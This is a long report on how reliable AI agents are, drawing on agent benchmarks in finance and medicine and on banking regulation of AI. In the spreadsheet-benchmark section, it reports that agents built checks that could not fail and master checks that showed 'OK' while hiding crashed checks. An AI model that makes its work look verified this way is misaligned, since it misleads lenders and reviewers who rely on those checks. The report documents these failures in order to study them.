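Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Anthropic's Claude models ahead of the rest, but discrimination did not improve correspondingly. On GAIA, the least accurate agent scored 0.38 for calibration and 0.73 for discrimination, while the most accurate scored 0.79 and 0.57. The more accurate agent was much better at estimating its overall success rate but worse at identifying the questions it had got wrong.

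The results for τ-bench are harder to interpret. The paper's main text reports that discrimination has generally improved there, but the detailed plots in the appendix show severe overconfidence in all the agents, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. For most agents, keeping only the attempts they were most confident about raised accuracy no more than a random selection would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With 26 tasks, a few failures can change these scores substantially.

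Most customers cannot see a model's internal probabilities, so the researchers asked agents to state their confidence instead. The results therefore apply to the confidence estimates a bank or clinic could get by asking an agent.

### Safety

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

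A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On τ-bench, the rules cover unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks, and cases where a customer talks the agent out of following the policy.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The newest models broke rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. However, the safety score may not distinguish rare severe violations from more frequent minor ones. An agent that causes a severe violation in 1 of 100 tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4 of 100. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score and recommend treating it as a separate hard limit.

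### Two years of models

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 allow a comparison across two years.

| | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench (March 2024) | GPT-5.5, τ-bench (April 2026) | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
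| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the comparison overstates the trend. Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

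The finding of "small gains" depends partly on how the researchers built the score. Robustness makes up a third of the average and was close to 1 from the start, so it had almost no room to rise. About four-fifths of the difference between the two models on τ-bench comes from predictability. An agent that is always highly confident gets a better Brier score simply by being right more often. Outcome consistency and discrimination are better evidence that reliability is lagging, because they had plenty of room to improve and mostly did not.

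In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest of them from May. A later vendor test, Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of business tasks in all five runs, compared with 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The newer model was more dependable on those tasks, but it still failed at least once on about 42% of them.

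### The arithmetic of repetition

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The agent has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Developers who report the best of several attempts can therefore judge the same agent very differently from customers who need every attempt to work.

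Attempts at the same task are usually not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent with an average accuracy of 90% would solve 59% of tasks in all five runs if its attempts were independent, but 90% if it always solved the same tasks. Conversely, Claude Fable 5's 57.8% success rate across all five runs would fit an average success rate per run of anywhere between about 58% and 90%, so a buyer needs both figures.

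Long tasks involve the same multiplication. If a task has twenty steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the agent completes the task

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed about 99.7% of the time. The estimate is too pessimistic if the agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes. It ignores the possibility that one mistake makes the next more likely, as when an agent builds a plan on a wrong deadline.

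A second agent may also miss the first one's errors if the two share weaknesses. If an agent errs on 10% of cases and an independent checker overlooks 10% of those errors, only 1% of cases end in an uncaught error. But Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying the two rates underestimates how many errors go uncaught. In the worst case, the checker overlooks every error and the rate stays at 10%.

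### Ruling out rare failures

A company may want evidence that a severe failure, such as a payment to the wrong person, happens less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the company to be 95% confident that the rate is below p, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

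The company therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no severe failures, or about 4,700 in total if one occurs. For any failure rate p, the number of failure-free trials needed is approximately 3/p.

Few tests of agents come near this. Running the 26 τ-bench tasks five times each gives 130 attempts. Even if none failed severely, this could only show that the severe failure rate is below about 2.3%. The true limit is higher because the attempts repeat the same tasks, and it would be 11% if the repeats added no information. In Utah, doctors are due to check every renewal decision for the first 1,250 patients. If they found no severe errors, this would show that such errors affect fewer than about 1 patient in 400.

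The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the cases the agent will meet later. Three thousand successful renewals for patients with healthy kidneys provide very little evidence of how the agent will perform for patients with kidney disease. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure, and a crashed website is easier to notice than a bad loan.

Testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation requires. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours of testing to demonstrate. Safety engineers also work out in advance how a system can fail and limit the damage. A bank can similarly cap the amount an agent may pay out, which makes the largest losses impossible however the agent behaves.

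### Time horizons and the 50% threshold

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

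A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon does not show whether the model always solves the same half or solves every task in half of its attempts. Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The horizon also does not show whether the model can detect its failed attempts, or how serious a failure is, which can range from a wasted afternoon to a deleted database.

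Time horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. If that holds, models will become dependable on tasks of a given length, but later than the 50% horizon suggests. At the current pace, models' 80% horizon would take about 14 months to grow from one hour to 14.5 hours.

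The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

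It is also unclear how far METR's results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR also found weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Credit decisions and triage calls need this kind of judgement, and nobody can check the answers straight away.

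### Objections to the reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with a single harness, and a different one might have produced a different pattern. Neither benchmark contains a loan file, a patient, a court form or a software release. τ-bench is closest to the four fields because its agents move money under written rules. Its finding about wrong refunds probably applies to those fields better than its exact scores do.

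The researchers also concede that using a language model to judge safety raises its own reliability problems, and they plan to have people validate the results. They instruct GPT-4o, the judge, to rate exposure of personal data and similar failures as "high", at 6 to 8 points out of 10. In the final calculation, however, they count those scores as medium, at half weight, which makes the violations look milder than the judge rated them.

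The most fundamental objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. By their formula, an agent with 80% average accuracy could have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Greater capability therefore does force consistency up, but mostly in the last few percentage points of accuracy. GPT-5.5's 62.8% on GAIA guarantees almost no consistency. Even an agent with 99% accuracy could fail on the same kind of patient every time, or make its rare errors with complete confidence.

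Another objection is that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. The researchers answer that users can leave out the scores that don't suit their purpose. The objection matters less for consequential actions, since two applicants with identical files should get the same decision.

Engineers could also object that the study doesn't measure reliability as they define it, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues reply that nobody can yet define failure, typical use or operating conditions for a general-purpose agent, so they offer working measures until someone can. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a defined failure, defined conditions and documented evidence. An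 agent with a narrow job comes closer to that standard. The Utah agent renews prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs for patients who already take them, so the state could define failures and count them. But Pan and colleagues add that the evidence applies only to the exact system that produced it. If the company changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it has to retest the affected parts.

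## Finance: lending, payments, trading and deal analysis

To make a loan or an acquisition, someone gathers the documents, chooses which figures to use, does the calculations, recommends a decision and moves the money. Tests published in 2026 show that leading agents usually calculate well but often choose the wrong figures or miss what the right ones imply. These errors are hard to spot because a spreadsheet's arithmetic can be correct even when an input is wrong.

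### From the documents to the offer price

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 21 investment banking and private equity tasks that would take a professional 27.1 hours on average. For each task, the agent received a short request and a data room, the collection of files needed for the job. The data rooms held 19 files on average, including spreadsheets, contracts, emails and chat logs, and some files contradicted one another. Graders checked the work against an average of 84 criteria per task, covering the result, the use of evidence and the soundness of the assumptions.

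The best of the 22 agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. The next three scored between 54.3% and 54.8%, and 21 tasks are too few to show that GPT-6 Astra is better than them. Price was a poor predictor of quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 54.3% at $1.17 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 45.6% at $12.02.

One task asks how much to offer for a company called Corliss. The reference solution values it as follows.

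| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Sustainable yearly earnings | 7.520 |
| Value of the business, at 8.735 times earnings | 65.684 |
| Less net debt | −11.290 |
| Less working capital adjustment | −0.517 |
| Value of the shares | 53.877 |

Earnings here means profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The multiple of 8.735 is the median for similar companies. To reach the "sustainable" figure, the agent has to decide which customer programmes count under the buyer's own pricing rules. Corliss's reconciled earnings for 2025 were slightly lower, at $7.180 million. An agent that used that figure would calculate

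7.180 × 8.735 − 11.290 − 0.517 ≈ 50.9,

and undervalue the shares by about $3 million. The 4.5% error in earnings grows to 5.5% in the value of the shares because the debt stays the same. A reviewer who repeated the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

Hahn and colleagues found this kind of error repeatedly. In a lending task, agents correctly worked out how much a company could borrow, but from the wrong earnings subtotal. In a pharmaceutical royalty task, they applied the payment caps and milestone rules correctly to a forecast that omitted an entire sales channel.

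Agents also found important evidence without acting on it. In one acquisition, the buyer could cut $1.25 million from its offer by moving the closing date. Several agents noticed that the buyer had the right to choose the date, but every attempt by a frontier model missed the saving.

One wrong earnings figure can cause an agent to fail separate criteria on debt, fees, cash flows and investor returns, so a score of 57.6% does not mean that 42.4% of its reasoning was wrong. The researchers also switched off the tool that lets an agent ask the user a question, so that every run could finish unattended. A junior analyst who was unsure which earnings figure to use would ask a colleague. Agents that could ask questions might score higher if they noticed when they needed to.

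### Misread instructions and missing judgement

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail why agents get numbers wrong. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. To pass, an agent must answer every question in the task correctly and break only a few of the rules that make a spreadsheet easy to check and reuse.

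The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many of the failures concerned layout and upkeep. When only the accuracy of the numbers counted, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% of the hardest. The accuracy results are more relevant to a lender that needs one correct figure, and the pass rate to a team that has to maintain the spreadsheet for years.

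The researchers examined every attempt with a wrong numerical answer and found five main causes.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while a credit line sat unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
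| Building the model wrongly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product exceed 100% |

Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the wrong attempts by Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% for the weaker models. Stronger agents made far fewer errors in building and delivering spreadsheets, but no fewer reading or judgement errors. A lender therefore can't assume that the next model will fix reading and judgement errors.

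Most of these errors do not fit the claim that agents fail on unfamiliar cases. In one task, seven agents reported a company's total share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. Share capital is ordinary accounting, and the agents had all the information they needed. Neither Poeltl and colleagues nor Hahn and colleagues measured confidence, so their results can't show whether the agents were at all uncertain.

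The spreadsheets contained misleading signs of reliability. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it fell between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In another spreadsheet, a master check displayed "OK" because it counted only cells marked "FAIL" and ignored checks that had crashed. Poeltl and colleagues found master checks that hid broken checks in dozens of workbooks from several agents.

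An AI judge checked compliance with most of the quality rules. It agreed with human experts on 96.4% of verdicts but missed 11.1% of the violations they found, so the true pass rates may be even lower. The study gives no pass rate for human modellers, who also make costly mistakes. Poeltl and colleagues cite the example of Barclays, which bought 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers in 2008 than it intended because of an unclear spreadsheet.

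### A database with its own calendar

*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents on 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. The agents could search a database run by Daloopa, the researchers' employer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% of the questions correctly when it had the database and extended reasoning. Of its 46 errors, 29 came from looking up the wrong period.

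In one case, the agent had to find a company's revenue for the financial year that ended in March 2023. It requested "2023FY" from the database, assuming that financial years were labelled by the year in which they end. Daloopa labels them by the year in which they start, so the correct entry was "2022FY". The database returned the company's actual revenue for the following year. A plausibility check would probably have accepted that figure, since a company's revenue often changes little from one year to the next.

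The agents had no document explaining the labels. Claude's accuracy was about 95% for companies with a December year-end but 64.7% for non-US companies with a March year-end, a group of only 17 questions. Kim and Huang estimate that better documentation could address nearly two-thirds of the errors without changing the model.

This is the closest match in the finance studies to an unfamiliar case, but it was the database that was unfamiliar, not the company. March year-ends are common in Japan, and the companies' accounts were ordinary. A bank that tested its agent only on rare types of borrower could miss the problem, so it would also have to test each new data source with questions whose answers it already knows.

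The database also lists a company's forecasts by the date they were announced, not the period they cover. When agents were asked for the low end of a revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021, they commonly looked under the quarter the forecast covered and returned $60 million, from a later announcement, instead of the correct $56.5 million.

### Seven runs of the same agent

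A bank that finds such an error also needs to know whether the agent will repeat it. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same 18 questions seven times to a financial research agent supplied with a public benchmark, without changing its configuration. The agent met 105 to 123 of the 149 criteria in each run (70% to 83%). From one run to the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail.

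Some errors were much more consistent than others. The agent opened an Amazon filing for the wrong financial period in six of the seven runs, but made the same mistake with three other companies only in some runs.

The variation also makes improvements hard to judge. The researchers used an automated tool that changed the agent's setup one step at a time and kept the changes that seemed to help. It once kept a change after the agent met seven more criteria, although two identical runs had differed by the same amount. Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on the questions used for tuning, but by only 1.5 points on nine questions held back for the final test, well within the margin of error. A version tuned to save money cut costs on the held-back questions to about a third of the original.

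Galeone and colleagues then asked who could fix each of 20 failed attempts. They assigned 13 to the person who writes the agent's instructions, 3 to the engineers who run its tools and only 4 to the model. Four AI models that read the same records usually agreed about what had gone wrong, but most often blamed the model. These views are compatible because a model may make a mistake that a clearer instruction, such as "check the filing period", would have prevented.

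The study covers one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 20 failures come from only nine questions, so the proportions it reports may not hold elsewhere. A bank can still use the same method by running its own agent several times before and after each change.

### Checking the source as well as the sum

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 190 wrong answers from a public collection of financial agents' work. In 145 (76%), the agent relied on missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Another 32 (17%) used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation, and 8 compared figures that did not match in unit, company or basis. The agent used the wrong period in 3 cases and got the arithmetic or accounting wrong in only 2.

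A language model assigned these categories in a single call and no person checked them, so the shares are rough. The tiny share of period errors is far below Kim and Huang's 63%. The two studies used different questions and data sources, and a wrong year could count as wrong evidence under one scheme and as a period error under the other. But both studies found that very few errors were purely arithmetical.

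One agent in the collection reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The agent had opened the wrong table, so repeating its calculation would have produced the same wrong answer.

To check an answer, FinVerify first uses a language model to extract each figure, its period, unit and company, and a quotation from the source. Ordinary software discards any quotation that does not appear in the source, then applies fixed rules to check, for example, whether two figures cover the same period and whether the formula matches the standard definition. The system accepts an answer only if every relevant check passes, rejects it if a check proves an error, and abstains if it lacks evidence.

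On the collection that supplied the 190 errors, 46.8% of the agents' answers were correct. Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 76.7% were correct, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by an AI judge that only gave a verdict. On questions about figures filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a machine-readable format, 99.8% of accepted answers were correct. The method works best when an official record defines each number exactly. Such records are rarer for small borrowers than for listed companies.

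A citation alone is weaker protection, because an agent can faithfully copy a source that is wrong. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a NashNova Research benchmark of 230 questions drawn from real requests, therefore separates claims that the agent's own records support from claims that are true. Checking the facts in each answer lowered the leading agent's score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place. Average quality fell from 89.44 out of 100 on simple lookups to 79.18 on the most complex requests.

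### Limits on what an agent can pay or trade

The finance benchmarks end with an answer, spreadsheet or recommendation. Once an agent can pay or trade, its errors can lose money before anyone reads its reasoning. Banks and brokers have long used controls that limit losses regardless of the quality of the decision.

A transaction limit caps the size of each payment and, ideally, the total over a period. Suppose an agent may pay up to $10,000 at a time. If it got stuck in a loop and sent one payment a second for 45 minutes, it could pay out

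2,700 × $10,000 = $27 million.

A daily cap of $50,000 would stop the agent after five payments. The cap belongs in the payment system, where the agent can't change it, because an instruction to the agent works only if the agent follows it. If several agents can draw on the same account, the cap has to apply to their combined payments.

Dual approval requires two people to approve a payment before it is released. It gives the most protection when the two approvers rely on different evidence. If an agent copies the wrong account number into a payment request, two managers who read only the request may both approve it. One of them could check the account number against the original contract or call the supplier on a phone number already on file. People also miss errors in the work they approve, so dual approval does not replace a cap on payments.

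Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that stop an order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to have the wrong price or size.

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes when these controls failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an abandoned trading function. On that server, the switch still turned on the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when a customer's order was complete.

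Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which turned on the old function there too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

Knight's software followed old instructions in a system that let it trade without an effective limit. It was not an AI agent and made no judgement about an unfamiliar case. An AI agent with the same access could cause the same loss by misreading a number, and an effective limit would stop it too. Limits are much less useful against bad judgement. An order for the wrong company's shares passes every check if its size and price look normal, and a lending agent can make a thousand poor loans, each below its limit.

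### How banks test ordinary models

Banks use model risk management to find credit scores and other conventional models that are wrong, or that staff use for purposes they don't suit. It has four main parts.

An inventory lists each model with its purpose, owner and limitations. Without one, a bank may not know that two departments depend on the same faulty model. For an agent, a useful entry would also list its instructions, its tools and the accounts it can access.

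Independent validators check whether the method makes sense and whether it works on data the builders did not use. They could test a lending agent on old loan files with pages deleted, running each test several times.

Outcome analysis compares predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank should expect about 30 defaults. If the defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

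√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4,

so 45 defaults would be almost three standard deviations too many and a strong reason to investigate. Defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so a bank would also have to ask whether the economy explained the excess. An agent that writes "acceptable risk" gives the bank no number to test. The bank could require a default probability with each recommendation, but it would still wait months or years for the results.

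Monitoring for earlier warnings fills part of that gap. These include a change in the type of applicant or a rise in the number of recommendations that loan officers overrule. A bank that rents its model from an AI company also needs to know when the company changes it.

The April 2026 US guidance on these practices, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, leaves out generative and agentic AI. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. If an agent builds a basic loan spreadsheet, the guidance may cover neither the agent nor the spreadsheet.

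### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

In November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its bank examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. Despite its title, the framework is about the AI that banks already use. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, along with their future potential.

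The framework has six pillars. The last column below applies each one to a hypothetical agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the agent may take | It may pay approved invoices but not add suppliers |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong action | Whether the bank can recover a payment |
| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Payment caps, and approval for new account details |
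| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named manager who reviews reversed payments |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | A way to suspend the agent and pay by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Regular tests with fake invoices |

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tiers depend more on the possible consequences, how much power the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it than on how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether an action is reversible,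 how sensitive the data are and what the agent has permission to do.

This approach suits payments well, because the power to move money largely determines how much an agent can lose. It is harder to apply to credit analysis. An agent that only drafts a loan memo has no access to funds, but if it uses the wrong earnings figure and nobody checks the source, the bank could make a bad loan. A bank that put every drafting tool in the lowest tier would miss this risk. Examiners could place such an agent in a higher tier based on the loan decision that depends on its memo.

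According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

However, the framework places no new duties on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Much of the framework's advice describes what a bank "may" do. Banks will probably still read it closely because it indicates what examiners could ask about.

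In April, the agencies promised to request public comment on banks' use of agents, but it is unclear whether they have done so. In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) interpreted the OCC's latest risk report as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming.

### Brokers and state-supervised lenders

A 2024 notice from FINRA, the brokerage regulator, confirmed that its supervision rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. One of these, Rule 3110, requires each firm to supervise its business through written procedures and to make qualified supervisors responsible for it. If an AI agent sends a customer a misleading message, the firm is still responsible.

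These rules have more force than the OCC's framework because FINRA can discipline a firm that breaks them. But they were written with human employees in mind. A supervisor can review a sample of a broker's trades and question the broker about them. An agent may make far more decisions in a day than a broker, and its explanation afterwards may not reflect how it reached them. The rules don't specify how much checking is enough, so each firm has to decide for itself.

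The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, while states supervise many other banks and non-bank lenders. Two companies that use the same agent to offer the same type of loan may therefore face questions from different supervisors. State examiners received their own guide to AI in September 2026.

### Flexibility or a gap?

There is a reasonable case for excluding generative and agentic AI from the April guidance. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, while the leading models in the finance benchmarks are months old. Detailed rules about today's agents could soon require tests that no longer find the important errors. The OCC can more easily update its examiner framework, which it says will change with the technology.

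Whether a person or an agent makes the decision, banks must operate safely, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to tell applicants why they were refused.

State attorneys general took the opposite view in September 2026, arguing that Congress should close the gap. Their argument has grown stronger as federal supervision has eased. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that a new rule from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation makes formal criticism of banks harder and leaves banks more responsible for managing risk. The April guidance does not settle who should be accountable for each agent in a bank's critical processes, and a commentator in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name that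 person.

The case for new rules is stronger in lending than in trading. A broker must already have automatic controls that stop certain bad orders, whether they come from a person, an old program or an AI agent. Lending law, by contrast, mostly deals with results, such as an unfair refusal or an unsafe loan book, which can take years to appear. Applicants an agent wrongly refuses may never learn why. A duty to test lending agents before use and keep the evidence would address this delay without prescribing a particular technology.

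Under supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them independently and make a senior manager accountable for model risk management as a whole. The statement defines models broadly enough to include methods that produce qualitative results, so it can cover an AI system that writes credit assessments, and it does not exclude generative AI. The EU goes further for consumer loans by classifying the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk under its AI Act.

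The UK statement sets broad principles and lets banks decide how to apply them, which weakens the argument that a regulator has to leave out AI agents to remain flexible. But it covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it excludes smaller banks and non-bank lenders even if they use the same agents.

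## Clinical assessment: triage, diagnosis and prescribing

In the finance tests, agents often went wrong by choosing the wrong figure. When models are tested on medical cases, the most dangerous errors are usually omissions, such as a blood test the model never suggests. These are hard for a doctor to catch because everything in the answer may be sensible.

### From a complaint to a prescription

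Suppose a 67-year-old man who takes the blood thinner apixaban tells an agent that he has felt tired for two weeks. The agent reads the records it can access, asks questions, considers likely causes and decides how urgent the case is (triage). It then suggests or orders a test, a referral or a prescription. The man may be bleeding slowly in the gut, which blood thinners make more likely. Black stools would be a warning sign.

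At every step, the agent can do something harmful (an error of commission) or fail to do something necessary (an error of omission).

| Step | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Treating a diagnosis that doctors later ruled out as current | Overlooking a falling blood count |
| Asking questions | Suggesting a symptom, which the man then agrees he has | Never asking about black stools |
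| Diagnosis | Settling on depression | Never considering a bleed |
| Urgency | Calling an ambulance for ordinary tiredness | Not telling him to see a doctor today |
| Order | Prescribing ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding | Not ordering a blood count |

If the agent never asks about black stools, its summary will leave out the symptom that would change the decision, and a doctor who reads only that summary may well agree that the man can wait.

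In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, several versions each of 60 written triage cases and collected 960 answers. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This contrast fits the claim that agents fail on unfamiliar cases, although the patients were invented and ketoacidosis is not an obscure condition.

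### Removing the expected answer

Language models do very well in medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. The models may score this highly because they reason well about medicine, or because the exam questions resemble their training text closely enough for them to recognise the answers.

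In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. A model that had worked out the original answer should choose the new option, because the original was no longer listed. A model that relied on familiar patterns would be more likely to choose a wrong answer.

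| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, lost the least accuracy. The test is still an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Models may have learned from other exams that "none of the above" is usually wrong, and the researchers did not test whether doctors also found the changed questions harder. They also did not measure confidence, so the results cannot show whether the models were less sure of their wrong answers.

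All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) reports a related test on 2026 models. Specialists chose changes to patients' cases, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the right advice. Every model gave worse advice on the changed cases. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models still do well on specialist exam questions but less well on complex reasoning.

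### What models leave out

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark mainly to measure how much harm a model's advice could cause. Its 100 cases, from ten specialties, are based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients, with details altered to protect the patients' identities. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (so important that leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

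The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical search tools made the fewest. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was safer than none.

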